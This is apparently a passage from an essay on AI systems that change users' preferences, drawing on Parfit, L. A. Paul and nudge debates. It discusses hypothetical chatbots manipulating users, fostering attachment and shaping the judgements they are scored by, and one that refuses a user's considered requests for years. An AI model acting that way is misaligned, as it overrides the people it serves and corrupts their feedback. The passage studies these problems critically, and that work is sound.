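Parfit rejects the view that a person should give equal weight to all his present and future desires. He uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. On that view, he shouldn't sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative older self unless his present and future desires, added together, favour signing. Parfit argues that the young man's values are judgements about what is worth wanting, so he can't rationally give equal weight to what he now considers worthless. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because someone who already believes that a particular later view is better justified has in effect adopted it.

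This is a strong reason for an assistant to give a user's current values special weight among the several sets of scores. But Parfit's argument is about how people should act on their own values, so it doesn't follow that a system should defer to values it produced itself, such as those of the converted Bob.

Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks "only as his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could plausibly see doing so as a betrayal of the young man she married.

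The case for honouring an earlier commitment is easiest to accept when something impairs the person's later judgement. If a man makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, his later begging doesn't release the friend, because it comes from his addiction. Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order junk food may be similar. When a person's judgement is clear, though, Parfit notes that most people think they can always release someone from a promise, just as a general who orders an attack and tells his troops to ignore later orders can still order a retreat. The wife can refuse her husband only by regarding him as a different self from the man she made the promise to. A chatbot that reasoned this way could refuse a user's considered requests for years, on the ground that the person it answered to no longer existed.

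**Later endorsement.** Someone who has been through a change may know things that nobody could have told them beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2015) that people facing dramatically new experiences can know very little about what their futures will be like for them. Randell explains in *Familiar transformative experiences* (2023) that the experiences Paul calls "transformative" change a person and also teach them what the experience is like, which they couldn't have learned without it. A pupil who has come to love mathematics is better placed than her younger self to say whether the work was worth it.

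But a change can also cause the person to approve of it. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) opens with Dracula offering the reader a single chance to become a vampire. His minions think the reader should obviously accept. They have first-hand knowledge, but being bitten has also changed how they judge the choice.

Carroll and colleagues describe a dispute over nudges, which steer people towards certain choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposes that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. His test is much less demanding than requiring approval from every version of themselves that people could become. It would allow the tutoring of a pupil who wants to like algebra and later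 does, but would rule out nudging Diana while she is too tired to want it.

Scoring a system by natural preference shifts means judging it by the preferences users would have developed without it. This allows for people's preferences to change over time but keeps the system from shaping the preferences it is judged by. The method is attractive when a developer suspects manipulation but has no theory of what users ought to want. Its weakness is that the preferences people would develop without the system aren't always good ones. If a pupil would have gone on hating algebra without a tutoring system, the method gives the system no credit for her new enjoyment of it.

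These answers suit different cases. For the shopkeeper whose chatbot has become her evening company, her present satisfaction and later endorsement are the weakest evidence, because the chatbot produced both. A developer can learn more from what she wanted before, and from what she would want after some months with a plain bookkeeping assistant.

### Asking people in advance

People can have preferences about how their own preferences change, or "meta-preferences". Diana could settle her own case by telling the trainer on a Sunday morning to nudge her on weekday evenings, however much she grumbles. Bob could say that he never wants to develop a taste for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues can express meta-preferences in their model only indirectly, through scores for actions, and they suggest letting people score changes from one user state to another. That would also let Charlie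 object to becoming anxious.

*Constructive Alignment* builds its framework on meta-preferences, which it treats as limits on how a system may change someone. Besides bounded influence, which caps the size of the change, it proposes four:

- The system shouldn't deepen conflict between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back from the end.
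- Factual errors that shape the person's preferences shouldn't grow.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limit on factual errors would stop a chatbot from exaggerating how often people like the shopkeeper make serious mistakes, but not from making her prefer its company to her friends', since that preference needn't rest on a false belief. Looking back from the end has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have shaped the person who looks back. The researchers who proposed the framework also chose its limits without asking any users.

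Some evidence suggests that people's general wishes about AI are fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. This may overstate the stability, because it is easy to agree with one's own words. The question was also about the AI's behaviour, not changes in the user.

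People's particular choices seem less steady than their general wishes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked people's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney and found that their preferences shifted within days. It recommends asking people why they chose as they did and what they want the system to aim for, because choices alone don't reveal why preferences changed. If general wishes do last longer, a developer would do better to ask users "May I try to change how you feel about exercise?" than to infer the answer from a week of clicks.

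A user's advance answer is also only as good as her forecast of what she will want. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a survey that could test such forecasts. Participants predict how they will rate their preferences at two-week intervals over twelve weeks, then rate them as the weeks pass. Paul's argument suggests that forecasts will be worst for the changes that matter most. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that some people might come out of a war kinder and others more callous, and that no one who agrees to go can know which they will be.

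Slow changes are also difficult because there may be no obvious moment to ask for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* observes that love transforms people little by little. Neither smiling at someone new nor having coffee with them is transformative. Similarly, a user might agree to each evening's conversation with a chatbot without ever agreeing to the attachment that develops over a year. Asking her at the outset about that attachment, rather than about the next conversation, would at least give her a chance to refuse it.

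She would also need a way to change her answer. If she can withdraw it in the middle of a conversation, the chatbot can talk her out of it, but if she can never withdraw it, she is in the position of the middle-aged Russian. A developer could let her withdraw it only after a few weeks away from the chatbot. The wait would give a passing mood time to fade, but it wouldn't reverse a lasting change in what she wants.
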